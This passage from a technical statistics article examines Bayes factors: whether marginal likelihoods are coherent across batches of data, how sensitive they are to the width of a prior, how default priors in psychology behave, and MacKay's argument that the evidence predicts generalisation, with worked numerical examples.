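A continuous decreasing function that turns sums into products has to be an exponential, $g(l) = \exp(-\lambda l)$. Now split the prior between two settings, with losses $a_0$ and $a_1$ on the first observation. The first observation shifts probability between the settings at rate $w$, and this affects the score of the second. Writing out both totals and cancelling terms leaves $(\lambda - w)(a_0 - a_1) = 0$ whenever the settings also differ on the second observation. That has to hold for any losses, so $\lambda = w$. (The other solution, $\lambda = 0$,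 gives every observation the same score.)

The score has to weight losses at the same rate as the updating does. Suppose an analyst updates a uniform prior by Bayes' rule but scores each result by its average *squared* probability, so that $\lambda = 2$ and $w = 1$. One success followed by one failure then scores 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18 if the results are scored one at a time, but 1/30 if they are scored together.

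The proof assumes that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also covers only scores that are the log of a posterior average.

The total is also harder to interpret when the loss is not minus the log likelihood. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) points out that adding a term to the loss that depends only on the data leaves the posterior unchanged but rescales the generalised marginal likelihood. The ratio between the totals of two models with different losses can therefore take almost any value, depending on which terms the analyst included. Such a total can be consistent across batches without being evidence for anything. The analyst doesn't have this freedom in the corollary's case, because a likelihood has to be a probability distribution over the data.

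### Scores the theorem doesn't cover

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, recommend the Hyvärinen score, which falls outside the family and is largely insensitive to how wide a vague prior is. It uses the slope and curvature of the log predictive density at the observed data. Multiplying the density by a constant changes neither, so the score works even with improper priors.

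An analyst can apply it to the whole data set jointly. For the 100 observations averaging 0.3, the joint score favors the free mean over the null by 7.02, 7.00 and 7.00 (not in nats) for priors with $s$ = 1, 10 and 100, while the Bayes factor changes 95-fold over the same range. The joint score also doesn't depend on the order of the observations, so order-independence alone does not require sensitivity to a prior's width.

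But scoring the data jointly can give a different result from scoring them in batches and adding up the scores. Take three observations, 0, 0 and 3, with known variance 1 and a flat prior on the mean. The joint score is 2, where lower is better. Forecasting each observation from the ones before it and adding up the scores gives 1.67 if the 3 comes last and 0.92 if it comes first.

Dawid and Musio also find that the joint version can't reliably identify a true null. With a flat prior on the mean, it wrongly selects the free mean whenever $z^2$ exceeds 2, which happens about 16% of the time however large the sample. The one-at-a-time version fixes this, but its result depends on the order of the observations. Shao, Jacob and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score*. They note that different orders give similar scores in large samples, and suggest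 averaging over random orders in small ones.

Hans and Peruggia (2015), in *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio*, regret the loss of the coherent Bayesian framework. Dawid and Musio answer their critics in *Rejoinder to "Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules"* (2015), where they note that essentially every decision problem has its own proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting honestly. Someone who takes a particular decision seriously should use the rule that goes with it, which need not be the log score.

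Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, has yet another aim. Treating its scores as Bayes factors produces a contradiction in Wagenmakers's trial. When all ten results are scored together, they favour the null by 2.6 to 1, because the null gives each left-out result a probability of 1/2 and the uniform-prior model gives it 5/11. The same results favour the uniform prior by 8 to 1 when the successes and failures are scored as separate batches. The five successes favour the uniform prior by 12.9 to 1, and the five failures, scored after the successes have updated that prior to beta(6,1), favour the null by only 1.6 to 1.

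That would be a serious flaw if the scores were supposed to add up. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, use the method to estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data, and they object to turning the result into a single-number decision rule. A model's predictive performance after five successes isn't part of its performance after ten mixed results, so there's no reason for the two to add up. After all ten results, the uniform-prior model and the null both give the next pair a 1/2 chance of success, so they are tied on the next result even though the null did better on the last ten. Vehtari and colleagues see little difference between reporting that the null fits best and reporting that the larger model fits best with a rate near 1/2.

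Wagenmakers speculates at the end of his post that every other method of model selection is either equivalent to the Bayes factor or incoherent. Fong and Holmes prove something close to this for their family of scores. Whether it holds more widely depends on the definition of coherence. The definition has to require that each new batch of data be scored using only the posterior so far, because otherwise the joint Hyvärinen score is a counterexample. A Bayesian who wants a running record of a model's predictions has good reason to accept this requirement, since the posterior is supposed to contain everything learned from the data about the parameters. An analyst estimating future performance doesn't need to accept it.

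### What coherence leaves open

Coherence also doesn't determine which prior an analyst should use. The prior with $s = 1$ gave a Bayes factor of 8.6 against the null and the prior with $s = 100$ gave 0.09, and both values stay the same however one divides the 100 observations. Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, describe Bayesian inference as coherent "only conditional on the assumed probability model". If nobody believes the prior with $s = 100$, the value of 0.09 is still coherent, but it applies only to a hypothetical person who does believe that prior.

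Gelman and Yao think a prior is open to question even when somebody sincerely holds it. If people could write down their beliefs correctly before seeing the data, they ask, why couldn't they write down the posterior after seeing them? This argument seems too strong, because it's much easier to give a plausible range for one success rate than to weigh a whole data set by eye. Gelman and Yao do accept that breaking a problem into parts helps, and they are right that a coherent calculation doesn't justify the beliefs that went into it.

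Coherence does not require accuracy. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) notes that a model can also predict accurately at every input and still be incoherent, because coherence concerns how its predictions change as data arrive. Default priors can also cause incoherence if their width depends on the sample size. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) shows that a rule can be admissible at every sample size (no other rule does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere) while corresponding to a different prior each time. No single prior then makes the whole sequence coherent.

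Bayes factors are even incoherent in one sense. Lavine and Schervish (1999) show in *Bayes Factors: What they are and what they are not* that Bayes factors share a logical flaw with *p*-values when people read them as measures of support. The flaw appears in the invented trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress. With 20 patients per treatment, the specific hypothesis had a Bayes factor of 16.53 and the vague one 3.89, yet the specific hypothesis implies the vague one, so it can't be more probable. Multiplying the Bayes factors by the prior probabilities of 1% and 25% restores the right order, with posterior probabilities of 17% and 97%.

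Skipping that step can lead to mistakes. *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* (2026) describes a case where giving all the hypotheses equal prior probabilities led to a posterior probability of 0.12 for $\beta_1 > \beta_2 > 0$ but only 0.03 for the claim that the two coefficients aren't both zero. A Bayes factor measures how much the data should change the odds, and it can do this consistently across batches of data without ranking hypotheses by how believable they are.

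### Revising the model

Gelman and Yao's main reply is that good statistical practice breaks coherence anyway. Analysts use a model until it fails, then expand or replace it, and the new model is often one they hadn't thought of before. Strict coherence requires every later belief to follow by conditioning from one joint distribution fixed at the start, but nobody can write down a distribution that covers models they have yet to imagine. Gelman and Yao would rather check and revise a model than keep it coherent.

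This might happen with Wagenmakers's own data. Both of his hypotheses assume a constant success rate, which makes all 252 orderings of five successes and five failures equally likely, and only 2 of them separate the successes completely from the failures. An analyst who saw the results in such an order might well suspect that something had changed halfway through, perhaps the practitioner. If each half has its own rate with its own uniform prior, the data have probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, about 28 times their probability under the fair rate. The analyst who "incoherently" went back to the uniform prior for the second batch would have found the same ratio (5.33 × 5.33). Going back to that prior is therefore correct if the two halves have unrelated rates, though it is a mistake if they share one.

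The figure of 28 is too high because the analyst chose the place of the change after seeing it. Spreading the prior evenly over the nine possible places reduces the figure to 4.8. Even so, an analyst who hadn't considered a change beforehand can't reach this model by updating the odds between the original two models.

This limits what coherence can justify, but a running score still shouldn't give two answers while the models and priors stay fixed. After the analyst adds the new model, the product of its predictions must still be the same however the data are divided, with the order now counting as part of the data.

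## The case that the dependence on the prior is a defect

Critics also object to how analysts choose priors, which coherence takes as given. In much applied work, the analyst takes a prior from a textbook or a software default without deciding what the theory predicts, and keeps it because other choices would give about the same estimates. That is a good enough reason to use the prior for estimation. But the marginal likelihood then scores the prior as a prediction, even though nobody chose it as one.

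### A slope nobody modelled

Gelman and Yao illustrate the problem with two logistic regressions, which model the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In the first, everyone has the same probability, $\text{logit}^{-1}(a)$. The second adds a predictor $x$, which makes the probability $\text{logit}^{-1}(a + bx)$. Suppose the analyst has scaled $x$ so that both $a$ and $b$ should be around 1. Widening the prior on $b$ from a standard deviation of 10 to 1000 multiplies the Bayes factor in favor of the first model by about 100, but hardly changes the estimates of $a$ and $b$.

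Neither prior is plausible. If the slope is 10, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 increases a 50% chance to 99.995%. The narrower prior gives slopes between −5 and 5 a probability of 38%, and the wider one gives them 0.4%. In nearly every data set that the wider prior would generate, $x$ determines the outcome almost completely. Analysts who use such priors rely on the data to rule out the absurd slopes, which usually works for estimation.

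Gelman and Yao don't reject Bayes factors everywhere. They distinguish three kinds of problem:

- The "models" may just be values of a continuous parameter. One could call each value of the intercept $a$ a separate model, with the slope as its only parameter. Comparing marginal likelihoods is then ordinary Bayesian inference about $a$, and there is no difficulty.
- The alternatives may be truly discrete. A suspect either was or wasn't at the scene of a crime, and the evidence is a surveillance measurement with some unknown parameters of its own. Averaging over those parameters makes sense, if the analyst does it carefully.
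- The analyst may be treating continuous models as if they were discrete alternatives, as in the comparison between a slope of exactly zero and a slope that could be anything. This is where they think Bayes factors fail.

The arithmetic is the same in the second and third cases, so a badly chosen prior on the surveillance parameters could distort the verdict on the suspect just as easily. The difference is presumably that an investigator can find out how such measurements vary and base the prior on that. This fits their diagnosis that Bayes factors have no fundamental flaw and that trouble comes from integrating over "a parameter that is essentially unmodeled".

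Gelman and Yao think that choosing a sensible scale for the prior only partly solves the problem. They agree that in physics, knowing the units should determine the scale to within a factor of ten, but smaller factors still accumulate in models with many parameters. They are also unconvinced by proposals to use a conventional prior, because a prior is supposed to represent a population of cases to average over, and a convention doesn't. In their view, an analyst who defends Bayes factors as coherent and then uses a conventional prior has given up what made coherence attractive.

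### Priors that could have generated the data

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* that, before computing a marginal likelihood, analysts should ask whether the prior could generate the type of data they expect to see. If it couldn't, the marginal likelihood loses its meaning as a predictive score, and anyone can lower it by moving prior probability onto unrealistic parameter values. They advise users of marginal likelihoods that "you had better be willing to defend every detail of your prior".

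Their main example is a 2007 paper by Kanazawa called "Beautiful parents have more daughters". In a survey of about 3,000 people, the proportion of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among the rest, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a flat prior on the true difference, there is a 99.2% chance that attractive parents have more girls. But the share of girls among births is stable at about 48.5%, and outside extreme circumstances such as famine or selective abortion, the other factors researchers have studied change it by at most about half a point.

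The formula for the 100 observations also works here, with the estimate and its standard error put in. It gives:

| Prior s.d. of the difference (points) | Estimated difference (points) | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 8.0 | 1.2 |

Gelman and colleagues consider the first two priors reasonable, and both give a Bayes factor of about 1. That seems right, because a survey this small can't detect a difference of half a point. A Bayes factor of 4.3 requires a prior under which differences of 5 points are ordinary, and nobody who knew the history of the sex ratio would propose one.

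In this example the vague priors also ruin the estimate. The usual excuse for a vague prior, that it doesn't affect the posterior, holds only when the data are strong. Gelman and Yao make a similar point about an estimate exactly one standard error from zero. With a flat prior, the probability that the effect is positive is 84%, which would justify betting at 5 to 1 on an estimate most people would call noise. With a normal prior as wide as the standard error, the probability drops to 76%.

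"Every detail" includes features that an analyst can't see by looking at one parameter at a time. Suppose a regression has 100 coefficients, each with a standard normal prior. Each prior looks mild, but together they give a probability of more than 99% that the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients lies between 8 and 12. An analyst who expects most of the coefficients to be close to zero doesn't believe this, but the marginal likelihood depends on it.

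### Widening the prior without limit

The dependence on width has a startling limit. In the example with 100 observations, the Bayes factor for the free mean depends on the prior's standard deviation $s$, the sample size $n$ and the distance $z$ of the average from zero in standard errors. When $s$ is large, the exponential part of the formula settles at $e^{z^2/2}$ and the part in front of it is close to $1/(s\sqrt{n})$. So

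$$B_{10} \approx \frac{e^{z^2/2}}{s\sqrt{n}} \to 0 \quad \text{as } s \to \infty.$$

Whatever the value of $z$, a wide enough proper prior makes the data favour the null as strongly as one likes. For example, an average five standard errors from zero has a *p*-value below one in a million, and $e^{z^2/2}$ is then about 270,000. With $n = 100$, the marginal likelihood is still higher under the null once $s$ exceeds about 27,000.

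Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, or Bartlett's paradox when they mean the effect of the prior's width. In the more familiar version, the prior is fixed and the sample grows while $z$ stays the same. Since $n$ and $s$ enter the formula only through $ns^2$, 100 times as many observations have the same effect as a prior ten times wider. With $s = 1$ and $z = 3$, the Bayes factor for the free mean is 8.6 at 100 observations, 0.90 at 10,000 and 0.09 at a million, while the *p*-value stays at 0.003.

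The large-sample version is fairly easy to defend. An average three standard errors from zero in a million observations is an average of 0.003. Typical values under the prior with $s = 1$ are several hundred times larger, so the null predicted the data better. The defense is harder when the data stay fixed and only the prior widens. The average is still 0.3, and a defender has to say that the null wins because the alternative has changed into a worse hypothesis. That is correct if somebody holds the new hypothesis, but critics doubt that anybody does.

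One might hope to avoid the problem with an improper prior that has the same height $c$ over the whole line. Like any constant multiplying a prior, $c$ cancels from the posterior but not from the Bayes factor. The marginal likelihood of the free mean includes the integral of $c \times N(\bar{y}; \mu, 1/n)$ over all $\mu$, which is just $c$, so

$$B_{10} = \frac{c}{N(\bar{y}; 0, 1/n)} = c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{n}}\; e^{z^2/2} \approx 22.6\,c.$$

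Nothing in the problem determines $c$. Setting $c = 1$ gives a Bayes factor of 22.6 if the measurements are in metres and 2,256 if they are in centimetres, so it isn't a neutral choice. Replacing the flat prior with a very wide proper one doesn't help. A uniform prior from $-L$ to $L$ has height $1/(2L)$, so the Bayes factor is about $11.3/L$ and goes to zero as $L$ grows.

There is one harmless use of improper priors. If both models share a parameter that means the same thing in each, such as the standard deviation of the measurements, they can share an improper prior on it and the constant cancels from the ratio. (Intrinsic Bayes factors deal with the other parameters by using some of the data to turn an improper prior into a proper one.)

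Gelman and colleagues call the failure of improper priors perhaps "the least concerning aspect" of the Bayes factor. An analyst who uses an improper prior gets no definite answer and can see that something is wrong. But a proper prior with $s = 100$ gives a Bayes factor of 11 to 1 in favour of the null, which the analyst could mistake for a finding.

### Default scales

In psychology, the prior is often the default in a software package. The standard Bayesian *t*-test concerns the effect size, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the measurements. Under the alternative hypothesis, the effect size has a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails. Half of its probability lies between $-r$ and $r$, where $r$ is the scale. Jeffreys used $r = 1$, and a common default today is 0.707. That default still gives a 22% probability to effects of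 more than two standard deviations, which would be enormous for most psychological experiments.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that this default test is "prejudiced against small effects", and that most researchers leave the default unchanged even though its inventors said researchers could replace it. A rough calculation, using a normal prior of standard deviation 0.707 in place of the Cauchy prior, shows how this prejudice arises. If the true effect is 0.2, and 50 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 average exactly 0.2, the data still favour no effect by about 2 to 1. With a prior of standard deviation 0.2, they very slightly favour an effect.

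*Prior sensitivity of null hypothesis Bayesian testing* (Hoijtink, 2022) studied four Bayes factors at their recommended default scales. Each was usually biased either for or against the null hypothesis, and users couldn't predict how the test would behave. The formula for the normal mean shows one way this can happen. The Bayes factor in favour of the null is largest when the observed effect is exactly zero, where it equals $\sqrt{1 + ns^2}$. With $s = 0.707$, this maximum is 3.3 for 20 observations and 22 for 1,000. A researcher with 20 observations therefore can't get strong evidence for the null, but there is no limit on the evidence against it.

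Hoijtink proposes choosing the scale so that the Bayes factor favours the null by exactly 19 when the observed effect is zero. (Odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a probability of 95% if the two hypotheses were equally probable at the start.) In the normal example this requires $ns^2 = 360$, so $s$ is 4.2 for 20 observations, 1.9 for 100 and 0.6 for 1,000. The test now behaves in a known way, but its prior is even harder to interpret as a prediction, since no theory implies that recruiting more people makes an effect smaller. A prior whose width depends on the sample size can also make the analyst's inferences incoherent. Hoijtink acknowledges that the proposal doesn't solve every problem and treats the choice of 19 as open to debate.

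*Error probabilities in default Bayesian hypothesis testing* (2016) describes the same kind of imbalance and proposes a different calibration. It accepts that a Bayes factor can naturally support one hypothesis more easily than the other, which is fine if the prior expresses a belief, because the imbalance then follows from that belief. But default priors don't express anyone's beliefs, so nothing justifies a severe imbalance.

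Hoijtink also found that the sensitivity to scale disappears for "informative hypotheses", which concern the direction or ordering of effects. Any prior centred on zero gives half its probability to a positive mean and half to a negative one, however wide it is. For the 100 observations, the Bayes factor for a positive mean over a negative one is about 700 to 1 with $s = 1$ and 740 to 1 with $s = 100$. The hundredfold swings come from comparing a single point with a spread-out alternative, so researchers who only want to know the direction of an effect can avoid them.

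### How large the effect is in practice

The best-known exchange on default Bayes factors in psychology began with Tendeiro and Kiers (2019), in *A Review of Issues About Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing*. They consider the Bayesian test an improvement on *p*-values but list 11 issues with it. Among other things, they recommend giving more weight to the models' posterior probabilities, because these answer the question researchers usually have. These probabilities would still depend on the prior, since the Bayes factor is part of their calculation.

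Van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers (2022), in *Advantages Masquerading as “Issues” in Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, replied that Tendeiro and Kiers were too pessimistic and that several of the issues they raised are strengths. Bayesian Spectacles' *Concerns About the Default Cauchy Are Often Exaggerated* quotes their answer to the objection that the default prior is too wide. In their experience, replacing it with another reasonable prior has "only a modest impact on the Bayes factor". Changing the statistical model, transforming a variable or treating outliers differently typically matters much more.

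"Modest" and Gelman and Yao's factor of 100 are both right, because the possible drop in the marginal likelihood depends on how much the prior is widened. If a bell-shaped prior centred on zero becomes $k$ times wider, its height at any point falls by at most a factor of $k$, so the marginal likelihood does too. Heck, Boehm and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Applications of the Bayes Factor in Psychological Research*, give a typical case. They compared the body mass index of heart patients with and without a distressed personality type. When the Cauchy scale tripled from 0.5 to 1.5, the Bayes factor in favour of no difference rose from 3.2 to 7.9, a factor of 2.5. In another of their examples, on whether online therapy for depression is no worse than standard therapy, the Bayes factor stayed between 49 and 105 for scales from 0.3 to 1.5.

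The disagreement is mostly about which prior widths an analyst might reasonably have chosen. For a standardised effect size in psychology, the width may be between 0.3 and 1.5. For a raw regression slope, it could easily be between 10 and 1000, because nobody has thought about what it should be.

Tendeiro and Kiers (2022), in *On the white, the black, and the many shades of gray in between*, defended their original position and criticised the reply. They also coordinated the section on null hypotheses in the review by Heck and colleagues. That section gives their two main worries. The first is that few theories imply an effect of exactly zero. The second is that readers take support for the null over one particular alternative as support for the null in general. In their illustration, the data favour no effect over an effect of 0.8 by 8.2 to 1, but they also favour an effect of 0.3 over no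 effect by 10 to 1.

They suggest supplementing the test with estimates of the effect, but van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers dispute that estimation gives a more complete picture. Schad and colleagues also resist using estimation as a substitute, a mistake two of them admit to making in earlier papers. A 95% interval that excludes zero may suggest an effect, but it doesn't measure how much the data support including one in the model. This argument is much stronger when the effect could plausibly be exactly zero, as with extrasensory perception, than when everyone already agrees that it isn't.

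### Giving the prior some content

The most direct reply to the critics is to use a prior that somebody would defend. Vanpaemel recommended this in arguing that theory belongs in the prior, and such a prior gives different results from a default one. Heck and colleagues imagine that 40 people each guess which of two cards hides a picture, and 26 guess correctly. A believer in extrasensory perception who expects the ability to be weak might put a flat prior on hit rates between 0.5 and 0.6. The Bayes factor in favour of the ability over chance is 2.83 with this prior and 1.16 with a default prior that is flat from 0 to 1. A sceptic who had given the ability a 10% chance would now give it 24% using the believer's prior and 11% using the default.

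The default prior here includes hit rates near zero and near one, which no believer predicts, so its Bayes factor of 1.16 doesn't test the believer's hypothesis. The critics would agree, but they object that real analyses often look like the second case, and that the people reporting them still describe the result as evidence about the believer's hypothesis.

Schad and colleagues build their workflow around this problem. In their worked example, from the study of sentence comprehension, they take the prior from a meta-analysis of earlier experiments and simulate data from it to see whether the results look plausible. They then fit the model, compare its predictions with the data, check that the computed Bayes factor is stable and accurate, and see how it varies with the prior. This is close to what Gelman and colleagues ask for. Michael Betancourt, who co-wrote both papers, writes in *Calibrating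 Model-Based Inferences and Decisions* (2018) that choosing priors only to get well-behaved posteriors is "grossly insufficient" for meaningful marginal likelihoods. He recommends simulating many data sets from the competing models and counting how often the comparison picks the wrong one, so that a fragile comparison shows up as a high error rate.

But the simulations draw their parameters from the same priors, so the error rates assume that those priors are right. Someone still has to judge whether the simulated data are plausible. An expert who knows what normal results look like can do this for reading times or hit rates. It is much harder for a model with thousands of parameters that have no individual meaning.

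### Reporting the whole curve

Another reply is to report the Bayes factor for a range of prior widths. This is quick in simple models, but in complex ones each new width can require refitting the model, which may take hours or days. In April 2026 Bartoš and colleagues published a method that needs only one extra fit.

The analyst first computes the Bayes factor at a single reference width $s_0$. The extra fit is of an extended model in which the width itself is unknown and has a flat prior over the range of interest. After the data, the posterior density of each width is proportional to the marginal likelihood at that width. So the Bayes factor at any other width is

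$$B_{10}(s) = B_{10}(s_0) \times \frac{p(s \mid y)}{p(s_0 \mid y)}.$$

Estimating the two densities also takes little computation. The width affects the data only through the model's parameters, so the likelihood cancels from the calculation and only the prior has to be evaluated again.

They tried the method on data from a replication of the facial feedback hypothesis, which holds that smiling makes things seem funnier. The 53 people in the smiling condition gave slightly lower ratings than the 57 in the pouting condition, and the data favoured the null hypothesis at every prior width examined. They also reanalysed the nine experiments in which Daryl Bem reported evidence of precognition. Refitting the models at ten widths took about 13 minutes, while one version of the new method took less than a minute and another added about a second to an ordinary fit.

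In the precognition data, the Bayes factor for an effect exceeded 100 at almost every prior width up to a standard deviation of 2. An analyst who had varied only the prior would have called the result robust. But when Bartoš and colleagues added models of publication bias, which allow for journals' preference for positive results, the Bayes factor fell to around 1 or below at every width. This supports van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers's remark that the choice of model can matter far more than the choice of prior. A flat sensitivity curve therefore doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion.

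The analyst must still decide which widths the curve should cover. For the 100 observations, every width from 0.1 to 2 gives a Bayes factor between 4.4 and 18 for the free mean. Extending the range to 100 adds widths that give strong evidence for the null. Tendeiro and Kiers accept that sensitivity analysis eases their concern about the alternative hypothesis when the analyst varies the prior over *plausible* choices. If no width is more plausible than any other, the curve shows only that the analyst can't answer the question from the data.

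### A wider prior that hardly changed the predictions

A prior can become much wider with little effect on the Bayes factor. Kennedy, Simpson and Gelman (2019), in *The experiment is just as important as the likelihood in understanding the prior*, found an example in a model of risk-taking. A participant pumps up a balloon on a screen. Each pump raises the reward, but if the balloon bursts, the reward for that trial is lost. The data came from one participant, George, who did 30 trials sober, 30 tipsy and 30 drunk. One model used the same parameters for all three conditions, and a hierarchical model let them differ. Both had uniform priors, of the kind that Gelman usually warns against.

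When Kennedy and colleagues first simulated data from these priors, some simulated participants pumped the balloon about 200 times, whereas George never went beyond 10. The priors looked hopeless because the simulation had left out bursting. The experimenters had set the chance of a burst themselves, at between 10% and 20% per pump depending on the trial, so the model's equations didn't include it. At 10% per pump, fewer than 1 balloon in 100 survives 50 pumps, so someone who intends to pump 50 times and someone who intends to pump 200 times will both usually burst the balloon early. Once the simulation included bursting, the priors gave reasonable numbers of pumps, and widening them only lengthened the tail of the distribution a little.

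The Bayes factor fell somewhat as the priors widened, but it always favoured the hierarchical model. Kennedy and colleagues then shuffled George's trials among the three conditions to remove any real difference between them, and the Bayes factor did not favour the hierarchical model at any prior width. Some of this stability may come from cancellation, because both models contain uniform priors and widening them can lower both marginal likelihoods. Even so, a change in the prior affects the marginal likelihood only by changing what data the model predicts, so an analyst can't tell how much the change matters by looking at the parameter's scale.

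This result is telling because it comes from two of the Bayes factor's leading critics. They did not object to the wide priors after seeing what data those priors would produce. One data set from one participant can't show how often this happens, and Kennedy and colleagues say that a vague prior could well distort the comparison in other models.

### What the user of a prior would defend

Much of the dispute depends on whether analysts believe the details of their priors. One test is whether an analyst would object if a colleague replaced the prior with scale 10 with the one with scale 1000. If the analyst objects, and can explain why slopes in the hundreds are ruled out, then the width is part of the hypothesis and the Bayes factor should respond to it. That analyst should probably object to a scale of 10 as well. If the analyst accepts the change because it makes no difference, then the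 resulting hundredfold change in the Bayes factor doesn't reflect anything the analyst believes.

An analyst who is unsure of the width has an option between these two, which is to put a prior on the width itself. Suppose that for the 100 observations, every tenfold range of $s$ between 0.1 and 100 is equally likely. Averaging the Bayes factor over these widths gives about 5.9 in favour of the free mean. Extending the upper limit to 10,000 lowers this only to 3.5, whereas increasing a single fixed width from 100 to 10,000 would divide the Bayes factor by 100. The result still depends on a prior, but this prior can be vague without changing the result much, and a person might sincerely say that they don't know the scale to within a factor of a thousand.

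This works for one parameter the analyst has singled out. It doesn't help with a regression that has dozens of coefficients whose priors are software defaults, and there the critics seem to be right that the marginal likelihood scores claims nobody made. The defenders' best examples, such as a forgetting rate or the orbit of Mercury, have a prior that someone worked out from knowledge of the subject. Gelman and his co-authors think such priors are rare in practice. Wagenmakers and his colleagues work mostly with standardised effects in psychology, where the widest plausible prior is about five times as wide as the narrowest, and a default prior there is often close enough to one a researcher would defend.

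## The case that the evidence predicts generalisation

Many people choose a model for prediction by picking the candidate with the highest marginal likelihood, or evidence, and then fitting it and using it on new cases. It isn't obvious that this should work, because the evidence measures how well a model predicted the data while it was still learning, and the user cares about the predictions it will make afterwards. The case in favour began with David MacKay's experiments on neural networks, and two later theorems gave it some mathematical support.

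### Choosing a network from its training data

Training sets the weights of a neural network, but somebody has to choose the number of hidden units and the strength of the penalty on large weights (weight decay). Choosing these to minimise the error on the training data produces networks that fit the noise. The usual remedy is to hold back some data and choose the network that predicts it best.

MacKay proposed using the marginal likelihood for this. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, has the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero, and a stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower prior. So a network with a given number of hidden units and rate of weight decay has a marginal likelihood, which MacKay approximated by treating the posterior as normal around the best-fitting weights.

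In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay tested whether the evidence predicts generalisation by comparing a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation problem. The networks with the lowest training error did not have the lowest error on a separate test set, but MacKay described the correlation between the log evidence and the test error as "extremely good".

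The correlation between the evidence and test error was much poorer when all the weights had to decay at the same rate. MacKay calls that scheme inconsistent because it can penalise two networks differently even when they make identical predictions. For example, if we record the inputs in centimetres instead of metres, an equivalent network has input weights 100 times smaller and the same output weights. Letting the input and output weights decay at separate rates removes the problem.

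MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, concluded that evidence and generalisation correlate well for models that suit the problem, and that the Bayesian approach helps to detect poor assumptions. On this view, a poor match between evidence and test error is a sign that the models need rethinking. Lotfi and colleagues report that MacKay advised looking for new model structures with higher evidence in that situation.

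With weight decay, the poor match did point to a real fault. But the advice makes the original claim hard to test, because any failure of the correlation can be blamed on the models instead of the evidence. A fair test would require judging which models suit the problem before seeing the test errors.

MacKay's method also has practical advantages that do not depend on that argument. He points out that it needs no validation set, so all the data can go into training, and that an analyst can adjust many settings at once by following the gradient of the evidence. An entry tuned this way won a prediction competition by a significant margin.

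The evidence is also less noisy than an error measured on held-out data. In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay fitted curves to 37 points and had to choose the strength of the penalty on the coefficients. Using the evidence, he estimated it with a one-standard-error range of 1.3 to 5.0. The best values on two test sets, each more than twice as large as the training set, were spread more widely than this range.

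The same paper compares different families of curves, including polynomials, splines and small neural networks. On one data set, which MacKay had generated from a Hermite function, Hermite functions had the highest evidence. Their evidence was more than a million times the runner-up's, a difference of 15 nats in log evidence. The same family had done worst on another data set.

MacKay was open about the gap in the argument. The correlation with generalisation was an empirical finding, and no theory yet explained it.

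### The evidence as a sum of cross-validation scores

One explanation comes from cross-validation. The leave-$p$-out version holds back every possible test set of $p$ observations in turn. Let $S(p)$ be the resulting score, meaning the average log probability the model gives to a held-out observation after training on the other $n - p$. Fong and Holmes, who also proved that the log score is the only coherent one in their family, show in Proposition 2 that if the order of the observations carries no information, then

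$$\log p(y_{1:n} \mid M) = \sum_{p=1}^{n} S(p).$$

The proof uses all $n!$ orderings of the data. Each ordering has a row of $n$ numbers, the log probabilities the model gives to the first observation, to the second given the first, and so on. By the chain rule, every row adds up to the log evidence, so the average row does too.

Each entry in column $i$ is a forecast made after seeing $i - 1$ observations. Across all the orderings, every set of $i - 1$ observations comes first equally often, and each of the remaining observations comes next equally often, so the column average is $S(n - i + 1)$. The scores are the column averages, so their sum equals the average row total, which is the log evidence.

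With two observations we can check this by hand. The two scores are

$$S(2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(y_1) + \log p(y_2)\big], \qquad S(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(y_2 \mid y_1) + \log p(y_1 \mid y_2)\big].$$

Pairing $p(y_1)$ with $p(y_2 \mid y_1)$, and $p(y_2)$ with $p(y_1 \mid y_2)$, gives half of $\log p(y_1, y_2)$ twice over.

Suppose a success rate has a beta(2,1) prior, which favours success, and the data are one success and one failure. If the success comes first, the model gives it a probability of 2/3 and then gives the failure 1/4. If the failure comes first, it gets 1/3 and the success then gets 1/2. The product is 1/6 in either order. The scores are $S(2) = -0.75$ and $S(1) = -1.04$, and their sum is −1.79, which is the log of 1/6.

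So the evidence is an unusually thorough form of cross-validation. For 100 observations, a single integral covers all of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible test sets. No forecast in the sum uses the observation it predicts, which helps explain how a number computed entirely from training data can indicate overfitting.

However, the sum gives $S(n)$ the same weight as $S(1)$. $S(n)$ scores forecasts made from no data, while $S(1)$ scores forecasts made from all but one observation, which is much closer to what the user of a fitted model wants to know. Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of the terms come from models trained, on average, on less than 5% of the data. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, also finds it a bit odd to use validation sets as large as the whole data set.

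In the example of 100 observations averaging 0.3, most of the 4.56-nat gap between the priors with standard deviations 1 and 100 came from the first forecast. But if the observations vary around their average with a variance of 1, the two priors' values of $S(1)$ differ by only about 0.0001.

The identity therefore supports using the evidence to predict generalisation only where models that forecast well from little data also forecast well from a lot. This is plausible when one candidate is too flexible for the problem, since it tends to overfit small training sets badly and larger ones less. It is false for two models that differ only in how vague their priors are.

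### A bound on the loss on new data

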